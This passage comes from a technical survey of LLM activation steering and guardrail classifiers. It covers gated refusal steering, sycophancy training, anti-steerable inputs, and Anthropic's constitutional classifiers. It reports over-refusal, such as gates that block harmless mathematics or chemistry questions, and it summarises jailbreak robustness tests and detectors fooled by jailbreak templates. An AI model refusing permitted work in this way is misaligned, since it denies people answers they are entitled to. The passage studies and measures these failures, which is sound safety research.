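| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

These gains are large and the drawback is small, but the tests used kinds of request that were familiar from training. The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions that also supplied the harmless training examples. The harmful ones came from a benchmark whose 45 categories had guided the harmful training set. The results therefore give little evidence of how the gate performs on unfamiliar kinds of request.

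### AlphaSteer: a transformation that vanishes on benign activations

Sheng and colleagues replace the switch with a matrix Δ, a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another:

*h*′ = *h* + *λ*Δ*h*

The steering now depends on the activations. Δ*h* is meant to be close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal vector for malicious ones. The matrix is constructed in two stages.

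The first stage protects benign prompts. Sheng and colleagues collect activations from many such prompts as the columns of a matrix *H*<sub>b</sub> and look for directions along which these activations have almost no component. They decompose *H*<sub>b</sub>*H*<sub>b</sub><sup>T</sup> into a set of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the benign activations lies along it. The directions with an eigenvalue of zero form the null space. If the columns of *U* are those directions, the projection *P* = *UU*<sup>T</sup> keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space, which is close to zero for the collected benign prompts.

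To produce refusals, the second stage uses regression to find a matrix *M* that maps what is left of each malicious activation as closely as possible to the refusal vector, with a penalty to discourage overfitting. The final transformation is Δ = *MP*.

The method guarantees no steering only for prompts whose activations resemble those of the collected benign prompts. Suppose activations consist of three numbers, and the third is always 0 for the collected benign prompts and 2 for the malicious ones. The projection discards the first two numbers, and the regression learns to multiply the third by half the refusal vector. The benign prompts then get no steering, and the malicious ones get the full vector. But a new kind of harmless prompt whose third number is 1 gets half the refusal vector.

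AlphaSteer treats activity as evidence for refusing when it lies in directions that familiar benign prompts don't use. It has no explicit threshold, but its designers still have to choose what percentage of the smallest eigenvalues to treat as zero, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice.

Sheng and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using GSM8K as one of their two mathematics tests:

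| Method | Jailbreaks resisted (average) | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Refusal vector on every input | 100.0% | 4.0% | 65% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |

XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so this model answered three fewer of them with AlphaSteer. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B answered four and seven fewer, while the share of jailbreaks they resisted rose from about 21% to 97% and from about 25% to 98%, respectively. Results varied by attack. With AlphaSteer, Llama resisted only 63% of prompts from Cipher, an attack that puts requests into code. AlphaSteer's designers ran these tests themselves, and all the jailbreaks were built on the same 100 harmful questions.

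### ALTSTEER: using the model's own lean towards refusal

ALTSTEER, from August 2026, has a simpler gate. For each of the model's *L* layers, it computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and that layer's refusal vector, and then takes the average:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*L*) Σ cos(*h*<sup>*l*</sup>(*x*), *r*<sup>*l*</sup>)

Steering switches on if the score is above zero. Kwon and colleagues state that the score estimates how far the model's internal state already leans towards refusing, not whether the request is harmful.

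The gate therefore treats the model's existing inclination as evidence of the right behaviour, and that inclination can be wrong. If a model already leaned towards refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, the gate would push it further towards refusal. The gate may also miss the requests that most need a refusal, which are harmful ones the model is about to answer, because the lean towards refusal is likely to be weakest in those cases.

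The published results fit this concern. The gate fired on 76.5% of harmful prompts for Llama-3.1 and 80.6% for Qwen2.5, so it missed about a fifth to a quarter of them. It also hardly changed how often Llama refused:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BeaverTails refused | AdvBench refused | JailbreakBench refused | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.9% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
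| CAST | 83.2% | 97.9% | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| ALTSTEER | 73.8% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 93.6% |

On the three sets of harmful requests (the first three columns), ALTSTEER refused slightly less often than the unsteered model, so it had no measurable benefit here in catching harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer. Its benefit comes from a second vector, which moves the reply from a bare refusal towards an explanation or a safe alternative.

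#### Why zero?

Kwon and colleagues describe zero as a threshold that needs no tuning, because it follows from the definition of the score. The cosine is positive when the activations point partly along the refusal vector and negative when they point partly away from it. But zero isn't necessarily halfway between the refused and answered prompts. The midpoint between their average activations has a cosine of zero with the difference vector only if the two averages have the same length, which the method doesn't ensure.

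Whether a threshold of zero works therefore has to be tested. On these two models, it gave the highest accuracy of the five thresholds tried, at 89.5% for Llama and 92.0% for Qwen. The margin for error was small. Lowering the threshold to −0.1 reduced Qwen's accuracy to 44.1%, because the gate fired on most harmless prompts. Raising it to 0.2 made the gate catch only 1% of harmful prompts.

Averaging over all layers favours fewer false positives over catching more harmful prompts. On Llama, a gate using only the last layer caught 88.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 76.5% for the average. But the published precision figures (the share of firings that were on harmful prompts) imply that it also fired on about 9% of harmless prompts, compared with 2%. On Qwen, a gate using only the steered layer fired on every prompt.

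In the test, the Llama gate had a false-positive rate of 2%, and 95.9% of the prompts it fired on were harmful. The second figure depends on how common harmful prompts are, and they made up about 39% of the test. If one request in 100 were harmful and the gate's error rates stayed the same, only about 27% of the requests it fired on would be harmful. The proportions in the test match a pool of all the harmful sets plus XSTest and two mathematics sets. If that was the pool, nearly nine in ten of the harmless prompts were mathematics questions, so the 2% rate is weak evidence of how often the gate would fire on ordinary requests that merely sound dangerous.

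Putting a harmless, related question and its answer before each harmful request slightly reduced how often the gate fired, from 93% to 89.5% of 200 requests.

### When the gate meets a mathematics question

A threshold that separates harmful prompts from everyday instructions may not classify other kinds of text correctly. Kwon and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1 by comparing the gates from CAST, Latent Guard and ALTSTEER on data that none of them had used in training. CAST used layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25, both chosen by its own search. Latent Guard compares a request with prototypes built from harmful and harmless examples. For both Latent Guard and ALTSTEER, the harmful examples came from MaliciousInstruct and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The test data were two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH500, and two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench.

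Of the two older gates, CAST set a threshold that switched steering on for many of the mathematics questions, while Latent Guard's threshold left it off for many of the harmful prompts. ALTSTEER's score separated the mathematics questions from the harmful prompts more consistently. Kwon and colleagues present this comparison as plots of the distributions, without error rates. With CAST switched on, Llama's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 0.4% on GSM8K and from 31.8% to 1.4% on MATH500. Qwen2.5's accuracy dropped similarly.

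The researchers who ran this test had developed a rival method, so they had an interest in the outcome, and they chose which datasets to use. The same is true of Sheng and colleagues, who also reported the problem. They found that CAST scored 0% on both mathematics sets with all three of their models, which they attribute to the gate mistaking the problems for malicious prompts. Researchers seldom tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own, so CAST might do better if its designers tuned it. Still, two groups with different methods to promote found the same severe failure, and Lee and colleagues' main tests of the harmfulness gate didn't include mathematics.

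In Sheng and colleagues' tests, CAST cut Llama's mathematics score to zero but reduced the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered by only 2.4 points. Testing on XSTest alone would have revealed little of this problem, because XSTest covers only harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the Python question, and not sums about apples. A gate that reads activations can go wrong on text that no human reader would find suspicious, so designers can't find all its false positives by thinking up prompts that sound dangerous.

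### A detector that fired on none of 100 harmless prompts

There is also evidence that a gate can be much more selective. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) studies refusal in several kinds of model, including some that don't use attention. Its main example is Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary updated at each token.

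Their gate is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations to estimate the probability that a prompt is harmful. They trained it on harmful prompts and on harmless ones that sound harmful. It scores each prompt once, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system adds the refusal vector throughout the reply. In tests with 100 prompts per condition, the probe never fired on harmless prompts that sound harmful. Falcon-Mamba refused 12% of these prompts with or without the gated system, but 86% when the researchers applied the same steering to every prompt. The probe also never fired on two standard sets of general-knowledge and factual questions, so it didn't repeat CAST's failure on material unrelated to safety.

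A detector that fires on none of 100 harmless prompts could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At a rate of 3%, the chance of no false positives in 100 prompts is 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%. At a rate of 1%, it is more than a third. For a service that handles a million harmless requests a day, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 wrong interventions daily.

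This calculation also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, which is the bigger problem. Bosco and Srinivasan call the test weak because they had trained the detector not to fire on this kind of prompt. The same detector fired on 21% of the prompts in OR-Bench-hard, a harder set of harmless prompts from a different source.

The steered model refused 94% of that 21%, the harmless prompts that the detector had flagged by mistake, so steering reliably enforced the detector's mistakes. Overall, it refused 46.3% of the OR-Bench-hard prompts, compared with 32.5% without the safeguard. Bosco and Srinivasan also tried a simpler system that returned a fixed refusal message whenever the same detector fired. It refused 47.5% of these prompts and stopped attacks equally well. As in Zhang's experiments with counting objects, the result depended on the detector, and steering had almost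 no advantage over simply printing the answer.

Steering can even do worse than a fixed message. Bosco and Srinivasan ran a version of CAST that used their own detector but took its refusal vector from the running total that builds up across a model's layers, instead of from a single layer's own output. The detector worked as before, but steering Falcon-Mamba with this vector produced repetitive nonsense, and under 10% of its replies to flagged attacks were coherent.

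#### Learning the wrong feature

An earlier version of the detector, trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts, fired on 78% of harmless prompts wrapped in a jailbreak template. It had learned to recognise the template, regardless of the request inside. Adding harmless prompts in such templates to the training set reduced the rate to zero.

Perhaps mathematics questions would do the same for CAST. But someone has to notice the problem before they can make this kind of repair, and the repair doesn't always work. In Zamba2-7B, a model that combines attention with state-space layers, one of the two detectors still fired on every wrapped harmless prompt after the same retraining. Detectors can also miss attacks. On another model, RWKV-6, a well-known jailbreak template took the detector from firing on all harmful prompts to firing on none.

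### "I do not know" and "I will not"

Models also decline questions that they can't answer. A model asked for a fictional person's phone number should reply that no such number exists, but it may withhold a private individual's number to protect their privacy. A gate that detects a general tendency to refuse could fail to distinguish these cases.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, measured how similar the knowledge-based and safety-based refusals are inside six models. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts. Each set contains a question the model can't answer, a request it shouldn't fulfil, and a closely matched acceptable version of each. For each type of refusal, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activations on the acceptable prompts from the average on the refused ones.

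The two directions were close but distinct, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 (roughly 37 to 46 degrees apart) at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues then scaled each direction to length 1 and split it into a shared part, along the line midway between the two, and a separate part at right angles to that line. The shared part measured 0.92 to 0.95 and the separate part 0.32 to 0.39. The separate parts became pronounced only in the final layers, which Son and colleagues interpret as a model first committing to a refusal and then specifying the grounds.

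A probe trained to separate unsafe requests from their safe versions also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with 80% to 86% accuracy. But a probe trained on unanswerable questions was only 58% to 63% accurate at separating unsafe requests from safe ones, where guessing would give 50%. So a detector built from safety refusals is likely to react to many questions that are merely unanswerable.

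This is a particular concern for a gate like ALTSTEER's, whose score averages over every layer. The signal that distinguishes the two kinds of refusal is concentrated in the last few layers, so most of the layers in the average don't help distinguish them. An unanswerable question could therefore push the score above zero and switch on safety steering. The benchmarks Kwon and colleagues used cover harmful requests, safe requests that sound harmful, general instructions and mathematics, but include no set of unanswerable questions. Their refusal vector also comes from a different comparison, between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered, so the overlap could be larger or smaller for ALTSTEER.

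A gate like CAST's checks for harmfulness instead, so it may avoid this mistake. But whenever it fires, it enforces the one kind of refusal its designers built into the vector. Son and colleagues found that the choice of vector affects both whether a model refuses and the reason it gives. In their example, adding the safety-specific part produced a refusal on safety grounds, while adding the knowledge-specific part produced one about missing information. With the wrong vector, someone who asks for a fictional person's phone number might be told that sharing it would violate that person's privacy, and conclude that the person exists. A test that counts only refusals would miss this error, because the model was right to refuse but gave the wrong reason.

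Son and colleagues kept only sets of prompts on which all six models refused and answered as intended, so their data contains few borderline requests, which are the hardest for a gate to handle. A real question can also be partly unanswerable and partly unsafe, such as a request for the home address of someone who may not exist.

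## Steering a model towards an answer or attitude assumed to be right

Developers also steer models towards attitudes that they assume are right, such as standing by an answer when a user objects. They usually do this to reduce sycophancy, a model's readiness to agree with its user. In one example, a model correctly gives Brendan Canty's occupation as musician. The user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model changes its answer to poet. A model that resists such pressure will keep more of its correct answers. But developers who train this resistance are assuming that the user is mistaken, and when the model is mistaken instead, the resistance can stop it from accepting a correction.

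Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both effects on four small open models. They asked each question and then sent one of three follow-up messages. The first suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. The second supplied a reference note supporting the right answer. The third gave the same note as the user's own opinion, beginning "I think". From the replies they calculated two rates:

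- **Unsupported yielding** is the share of initially right answers that the model changes to wrong ones under pressure.
- **Rational updating** is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects when it gets the evidence.

The questions came from four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about obscure people and things), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (algebra word problems). Before any intervention, the two Llama models gave up more than 70% of their right answers under pressure, Gemma-3-4B gave up 50% and Qwen3-8B gave up 17%. All four models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when given the note, but only 40% to 56% when the same note was presented as the user's opinion.

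Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure using direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give one reply and less likely to give another. Every training example began with a right answer, so keeping it was always correct. But across the four datasets combined, the models' first answers were right only 45% to 53% of the time. Standing firm would therefore be right about half the time if users objected equally often to right and wrong answers, and usually wrong if they objected mainly to wrong ones.

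For Llama-3.1-8B, the training changed the rates by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Yielding to pressure | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On EX-FEVER and AQuA the model accepted correct objections much less often after the training, while on PopQA it improved in every respect. The training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and in nine of those 12 at least one measure of updating got worse. Some of these losses were very small, but in five of the nine the loss was more than ten points. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before the training and yielded more after it on every dataset.

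Ma and colleagues avoided some of this damage by adding examples of justified updating to the training. Llama-3.1-8B still gave in 26.4 points less on EX-FEVER, and its updating rose slightly instead of falling sharply. Even so, 7 of the 16 combinations improved on one measure and got worse on another.

The study's evidence always supports the right answer, so a model that believed every note it read would get a perfect updating score. Ma and colleagues also didn't test cases where the user is right but offers no evidence, which are probably common in ordinary conversation.

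### Separating yielding from updating

Ma and colleagues computed a direction for each behaviour to see why the two change together. The yielding direction is the average change in activations when pressure follows an answer, and the updating direction is the average change when evidence does. The cosine similarity between them averaged 0.40 to 0.84, depending on the model and dataset. At a similarity of 0.6, steering one unit against yielding also moves the activations 0.6 units against updating.

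Part of this similarity may come from how they measured it. They compared each follow-up message with no follow-up, so both directions include the changes that any second message would cause.

They then tried removing the shared part. Suppose the updating direction is (1, 0) and the yielding direction is (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the part of the yielding direction that lies along the updating direction leaves (0, 0.8). Steering against this remainder no longer moves the activations along the updating direction.

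They tested this only on TruthfulQA, in 36 settings that varied the model, the part of the network they steered and the aim of the steering. They called a setting selective if yielding didn't rise and both measures of updating improved. Separating the directions raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10.

That is weak evidence, because the test had only 120 questions. In six of the ten selective settings, each measure of updating improved by a single question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of selective settings fell from two to one, and Gemma's best result came without separation. Ma and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

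The evidence that steering reduces justified updating is also weak. Ordinary steering against yielding reduced yielding in 8 of 12 settings. Justified updating got worse in three of those eight, by at most four questions out of 75. The large losses all came from training, which changes the model's weights, so we don't know how much a steering vector would reduce justified updating on the other three datasets.

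### Inputs that a vector pushes the opposite way

Steering can also fail when the target is right. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that some inputs are anti-steerable, meaning the vector makes the desired answer less likely. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. For each question, they took the model's raw score for the desired answer, subtracted its score for the other answer, and measured how the difference changed as they increased the steering strength. On several datasets, the difference fell for almost half of the questions.

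Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested vectors built from seven kinds of prompt on Llama-2-7B-chat, using 36 of these datasets. All seven kinds had the desired effect on average, but they moved 29% to 43% of samples in the wrong direction. The share varied from 3% to 50% between datasets. These figures count changes in the model's preference between two answers. A small change often leaves the chosen answer the same, so fewer answers would have flipped.

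An average can hide the fact that steering pushes some inputs the wrong way, because a steering vector is itself an average. Suppose that in three training examples the activations for the desired answer lie 3 units to the right of those for the other answer, and in a fourth they lie 1 unit to the left. The average is 2 units to the right, so the vector pushes inputs like the fourth example away from the desired answer.

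Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how reliable a vector will be. One is how closely the differences for individual examples point in the same direction as their average. The other is how well the vector separates the activations for desired and undesired answers. They measure separation with the discriminability index:

*d*′ = |*μ*<sub>+</sub> − *μ*<sub>−</sub>| / √(½(*σ*<sub>+</sub>² + *σ*<sub>−</sub>²))

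Here *μ*<sub>+</sub> and *μ*<sub>−</sub> are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and *σ*<sub>+</sub> and *σ*<sub>−</sub> are their standard deviations, which measure spread. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, *d*′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, *d*′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

Braun (2025) develops these predictors in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that appeared online in 2026, and concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. A developer can use the predictors to detect that a vector is unreliable for a whole behaviour, but not to identify which inputs it will push the wrong way. The evidence for them also comes from only one model, from 2023.

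It is less clear how much the choice of training text matters. Braun and colleagues found that no kind of prompt was clearly better than the others. But *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that changing only the activations used to build a vector substantially changed how often steering succeeded, across three models and four families of task. The effective vectors captured what the model was about to do, which wasn't always evident from the text it had already read.

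For reasoning, even a direction that reliably distinguishes success from failure may be useless for steering. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on ChainSearch, the arithmetic search task mentioned earlier. By the end of a solution, a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.94. Yet steering along directions associated with correctness gave no consistent benefit. In one test on 256 problems, it corrected five answers and made four correct answers wrong. Another method, which searched directly for a vector that made correct answers more likely, corrected five and made three wrong. A larger model might behave differently.

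Anti-steerability is a failure of enforcement, so it needs a different remedy from a wrong guess about the target. In these experiments the dataset supplied the target, so better guessing would not have helped. Steering can also move the model further from the target on an anti-steerable input, which the accuracy formula given earlier doesn't allow for. If the target is also wrong, the two errors can cancel out, because pushing the model away from a false answer may favour the true one.

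### Following the letter instead of the meaning

Many steering experiments use multiple-choice questions, and a vector built from them may represent an answer's label rather than its meaning. Suppose a developer builds a vector from questions in which A means "acceptable" and B means "unacceptable", and then swaps the labels. A vector that represents acceptability should then favour B, but one that represents the label will still favour A and push the model towards "unacceptable".

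*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (August 2026) describes a test of this kind. The experimenters kept the question, the vector and its strength fixed and changed only how the answers were presented, including which label went with which meaning. They tried five rearrangements on NormBank, a dataset about social norms. In all five, the answer's original label had a larger effect than its meaning. A good score with the original labels therefore doesn't establish that a vector controls the meaning of the model's answer.

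Varying the labels in the training data may not prevent this. Tan and colleagues made the desired answer A as often as B, but their steering vectors still worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter. The favoured letter differed between datasets.

### Sparing reasoning that is already right

A vector meant to repair faulty reasoning should leave correct reasoning unchanged. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a vector in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*. They collected sentences from points where a model was uncertain how to continue, and had the model finish the solution several times from each one. They labelled a sentence as true reasoning if every attempt reached the right answer and as faulty if none did, and discarded the rest.

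The plain method subtracts the average activations for faulty reasoning from the average for correct reasoning. The two groups overlapped considerably along the resulting direction. When Wang and colleagues scaled the steering strength so that faulty reasoning received 1, correct reasoning still received 0.394.

They got a better separation with Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot within each group:

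*w* = Σ<sup>−1</sup>(*μ*<sub>true</sub> − *μ*<sub>faulty</sub>)

The matrix Σ describes the variation within the groups. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers that vary independently, and the group averages differ by 1 on both. If the variance within the groups is 4 for the first number and 0.25 for the second, the weights are 0.25 and 4. The direction then depends mostly on the second number, which separates the groups more clearly.

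Their system, DynaSteer, pushes activations harder the further they fall short of the average for true reasoning, and doesn't push once they reach it. It still pushes some correct reasoning. If the activations for true reasoning are spread evenly around that average, half of them fall short and get pushed.

DynaSteer also has a gate. When the model is unusually uncertain about a sentence, the system discards the sentence and generates it again with steering. The results for Qwen3-1.7B on three mathematics tests and two programming tests (HumanEval+ and MBPP+) include a version that uses the plain direction:

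| Test | No steering | DynaSteer with the plain direction | Full DynaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.6% | 81.5% | 82.9% |
| MATH500 | 69.2% | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| AMC23 | 40.0% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| HumanEval+ | 65.2% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| MBPP+ | 50.3% | 52.9% | 54.5% |

The better-separated direction gave the highest accuracy on all five tests. Wang and colleagues also argue that the plain direction harms correct reasoning more than it helps faulty reasoning. These results don't support that claim for the system as a whole, because the plain direction still gave higher accuracy than no steering on every test. The accuracy figures are net changes, so they don't show how many correct answers either direction made wrong.

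The gate mostly reduced computation, cutting the number of tokens by about 56%. Steering every sentence instead gave higher accuracy on two of the tests and lower accuracy on three.

### Correcting medical answers

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a more selective system. SingProbe is a small predictor that uses a model's activations to estimate the risk of a reply while the model generates it. A medical version, SingProbe-Med, uses these estimates to determine when to intervene in replies from AntAngelMed, a 100-billion-parameter medical model.

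The intervention changes the scores of candidate next tokens and leaves the activations alone. Ant Group trained a second version of the model on bad medical advice, such as wrong doses and drugs that are unsafe for particular patients. When the gate opens, the system considers only the tokens that the original model ranks highest, and recalculates the score of each:

new score = (1 + *α*) × original model's score − *α* × error-trained model's score

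Suppose *α* is 2 and the original model scores a dangerous dose at 5.0 and a safe one at 4.8, while the error-trained version scores them at 6.0 and 4.0. The new scores are 3.0 for the dangerous dose and 6.4 for the safe one, so the safe dose now ranks higher. But the formula contains no information about which dose is correct. It relies on the assumption that any answer the error-trained version scores higher than the original model does is wrong. If that version happened to give the right dose a higher score, the same arithmetic would suppress it.

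Ant Group tested one setting that continued until the system released control and another that stopped after at most 64 tokens:

| Change in the answer | Until release | 64-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that became safe | 12.58% | 11.72% |
| Wrong answers that became safe or uncertain | 25.03% | 24.30% |
| Safe answers that became wrong or uncertain | 1.84% | 2.53% |

The last figure was much higher among safe answers on which the gate opened, at 6.78% and 9.32%. Comparing these with the overall rates implies the gate opened on about 27% of safe answers and 83% of wrong ones.

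The break-even failure rate is about 13% for the longer intervention and 18% for the 64-token window, counting only fully safe answers as successes and excluding answers that began as uncertain. Ant Group's figures for the gate imply that roughly 70% of the cases in its medical test contained harm, far above break-even. In ordinary use errors would presumably be rarer, but the gate would also open less often, so both rates would change.

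Some evidence suggests that the gate stays closed when it should. On HealthBench, a general medical test, it opened on 4.69% of examples, and the score rose from 88.8 to 90.1. It never opened on five other benchmarks covering mathematics, writing and general tasks. When Ant Group applied the same correction to every answer, scores fell on five of the six benchmarks, including a drop from 66.7 to 60.0 on competition mathematics.

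The 64-token window kept 93% of the full repairs and added much less delay. The original model took 37.3 seconds per request on average, compared with 60.9 seconds when the error-trained version ran throughout and an estimated 39.2 seconds with the window. The window also spoiled more safe answers, but its length may not be the cause, because Ant Group also used a stronger correction in that setting (an *α* of 3 instead of 2) and considered more candidate tokens.

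Timing limits what either setting can repair, because the system can change only the tokens still to come. On harmful answers with an identifiable error, 55% of first interventions came at or before the point where the error became clear, and the other 45% came after it.

### Predicting whether steering will succeed

If steering is unreliable, a system could check early on whether it is working. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered replies from three small models. They varied the prompt, the steering strength and the intended feature of the reply, such as emojis, an explicit warning or the persona of a caring friend. Another model labelled each reply as under-steered if the feature was missing, over-steered if the reply was no longer a coherent answer, and successful if it was a coherent answer with the feature present. Across the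 range of strengths, only 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method.

The SteerBoost predictor needs only the first few tokens of a reply. It lets the steered model write them, runs the same tokens through the model without steering, and compares the two sets of activations. Because the text is identical, any difference comes from the steering. A classifier built from many small decision trees then predicts which of the three outcomes the full reply will have. The first two tokens supplied more than 75% of the information the classifier used, by a standard measure of importance.

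The predictor's macro-F1 was about 0.7 on features absent from its training data. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into a score for each outcome, then averages those scores with equal weight, and a perfect result is 1. The predictor caught 87% to 93% of over-steered replies but mistook 20% to 37% of successful ones for under-steered. A system that increased the steering strength whenever it predicted under-steering would therefore also increase it for some replies that were already successful.

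Fan and colleagues used the predictor to choose a steering strength for each prompt. Trying up to 20 of the most promising strengths found a successful one about 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating about 11% as much text. Enforcement therefore takes less computation and is more reliable, but the predictor takes the intended feature as given. If the target were a false answer, a fluent reply containing it would count as a success.

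## Guardrail classifiers: from a score to a decision to block

Blocking a reply is easier than steering it because the system only has to stop sending text, whereas a steering vector can push the reply the wrong way or make it incoherent. Blocking can still fail. While outside testers were attacking Anthropic's prototype, a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply. But most of a guardrail classifier's mistakes come from its score or its threshold.

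### From a written policy to a threshold

After the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, Sharma and colleagues built a second system in 2025 that guards only against chemical weapons. Its written policy restricts topics such as producing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and permits a much longer list of topics, including the colours of fireworks and the chemistry of batteries. Phishing scams are also permitted, because the classifier has to learn to recognise chemical weapons rather than harm in general.

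A language model that has not been trained to avoid harm generates the training examples by writing requests on each topic, with both harmful and harmless replies. Another model filters out refusals. The researchers translate and rephrase the examples for variety, and add harmless conversations collected from contractors. Examples based on the permitted list improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking too much of it.

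The system can't restart a reply that the output classifier has stopped, so the outcome depends on the highest score so far. If the scores after successive tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6, the reply ends there, even if the next few words would have brought the score back down. The classifier can also stop a reply too late. In a test on 10,000 replies to attacks, 117 already contained harmful information when it stopped them.

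Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds by trying many combinations for the two classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the limits were 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals for longer conversations and a 5% false-positive rate for single requests. On OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, the limit was 5 extra percentage points.

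This procedure only needs harmful text to score higher than harmless text most of the time; the score doesn't have to be a true probability. But the limits hold only for traffic that resembles the samples, and a guarantee about new traffic takes further statistical work.

The finished system blocked 95% of attacks built with techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more refusals.

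### What an average hides

The same classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times what they added on general traffic.

An average doesn't show this because it weights each subject by its share of the traffic. Suppose 1% of requests are about advanced chemistry, and the classifiers flag 26% of those but only 0.12% of everything else. The overall rate is 0.38%, the same as if they flagged 0.38% of requests in every subject, but a chemist asking those questions would lose about one answer in four.

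Sharma and colleagues think the GPQA rate reflects the limits of the classifier's knowledge, since telling a hard chemistry question from a dangerous one can require understanding the chemistry. To test this, they compared classifiers of different sizes, all set to 20% robustness, and found that larger ones generally flagged fewer of the chemistry questions in both collections. That supports their explanation, but a deployed system needs to be stricter, and the comparison doesn't show how far the rate would fall at that strictness.

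Choosing a larger off-the-shelf guard is a less reliable remedy. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on examples derived from more than 150 real policies in eight domains, scoring each guardrail by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful cases caught). IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian scored higher than the 5-billion version in finance (90.4 to 85.0) and law (80.2 to 66.8). The two models may differ in more than size, so this result doesn't contradict the finding about Anthropic's classifiers.

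Some of the higher scores for small models are weak evidence that they work better. The 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's LlamaGuard 3 scored 50.0 on code generation, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 13.8. But the smaller version scored between 46 and 52 in every domain, about what a guard would get by randomly flagging half the items in a balanced test.

Guards can also miss harmful content in particular domains. The 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 3 caught 69.8% of the harmful cybersecurity examples but only 7.5% of the harmful code-generation ones. A low false-positive rate in one domain may therefore just mean that the guard rarely flags anything there.

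Refusal rates still differ widely between topics in newer systems. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that the model refused 17.4% of questions from a standard medical exam and 99.4% of a set of rare-disease cases, though they couldn't establish that a classifier was responsible.

### A cheap test before an expensive one

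Anthropic published a successor in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. Some replies look harmless until one knows what the user asked. The exchange classifier was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they put a much cheaper test in front of it:

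1. A linear probe scores Claude's own activations at each token. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed the activations.
2. The system averages the probe's recent scores, so that one token with a freakishly high score doesn't trigger anything.
3. If the average passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange.
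4. The system combines the two scores and compares the result with a final threshold.

The combined score is:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55*z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45*z*<sub>classifier</sub>

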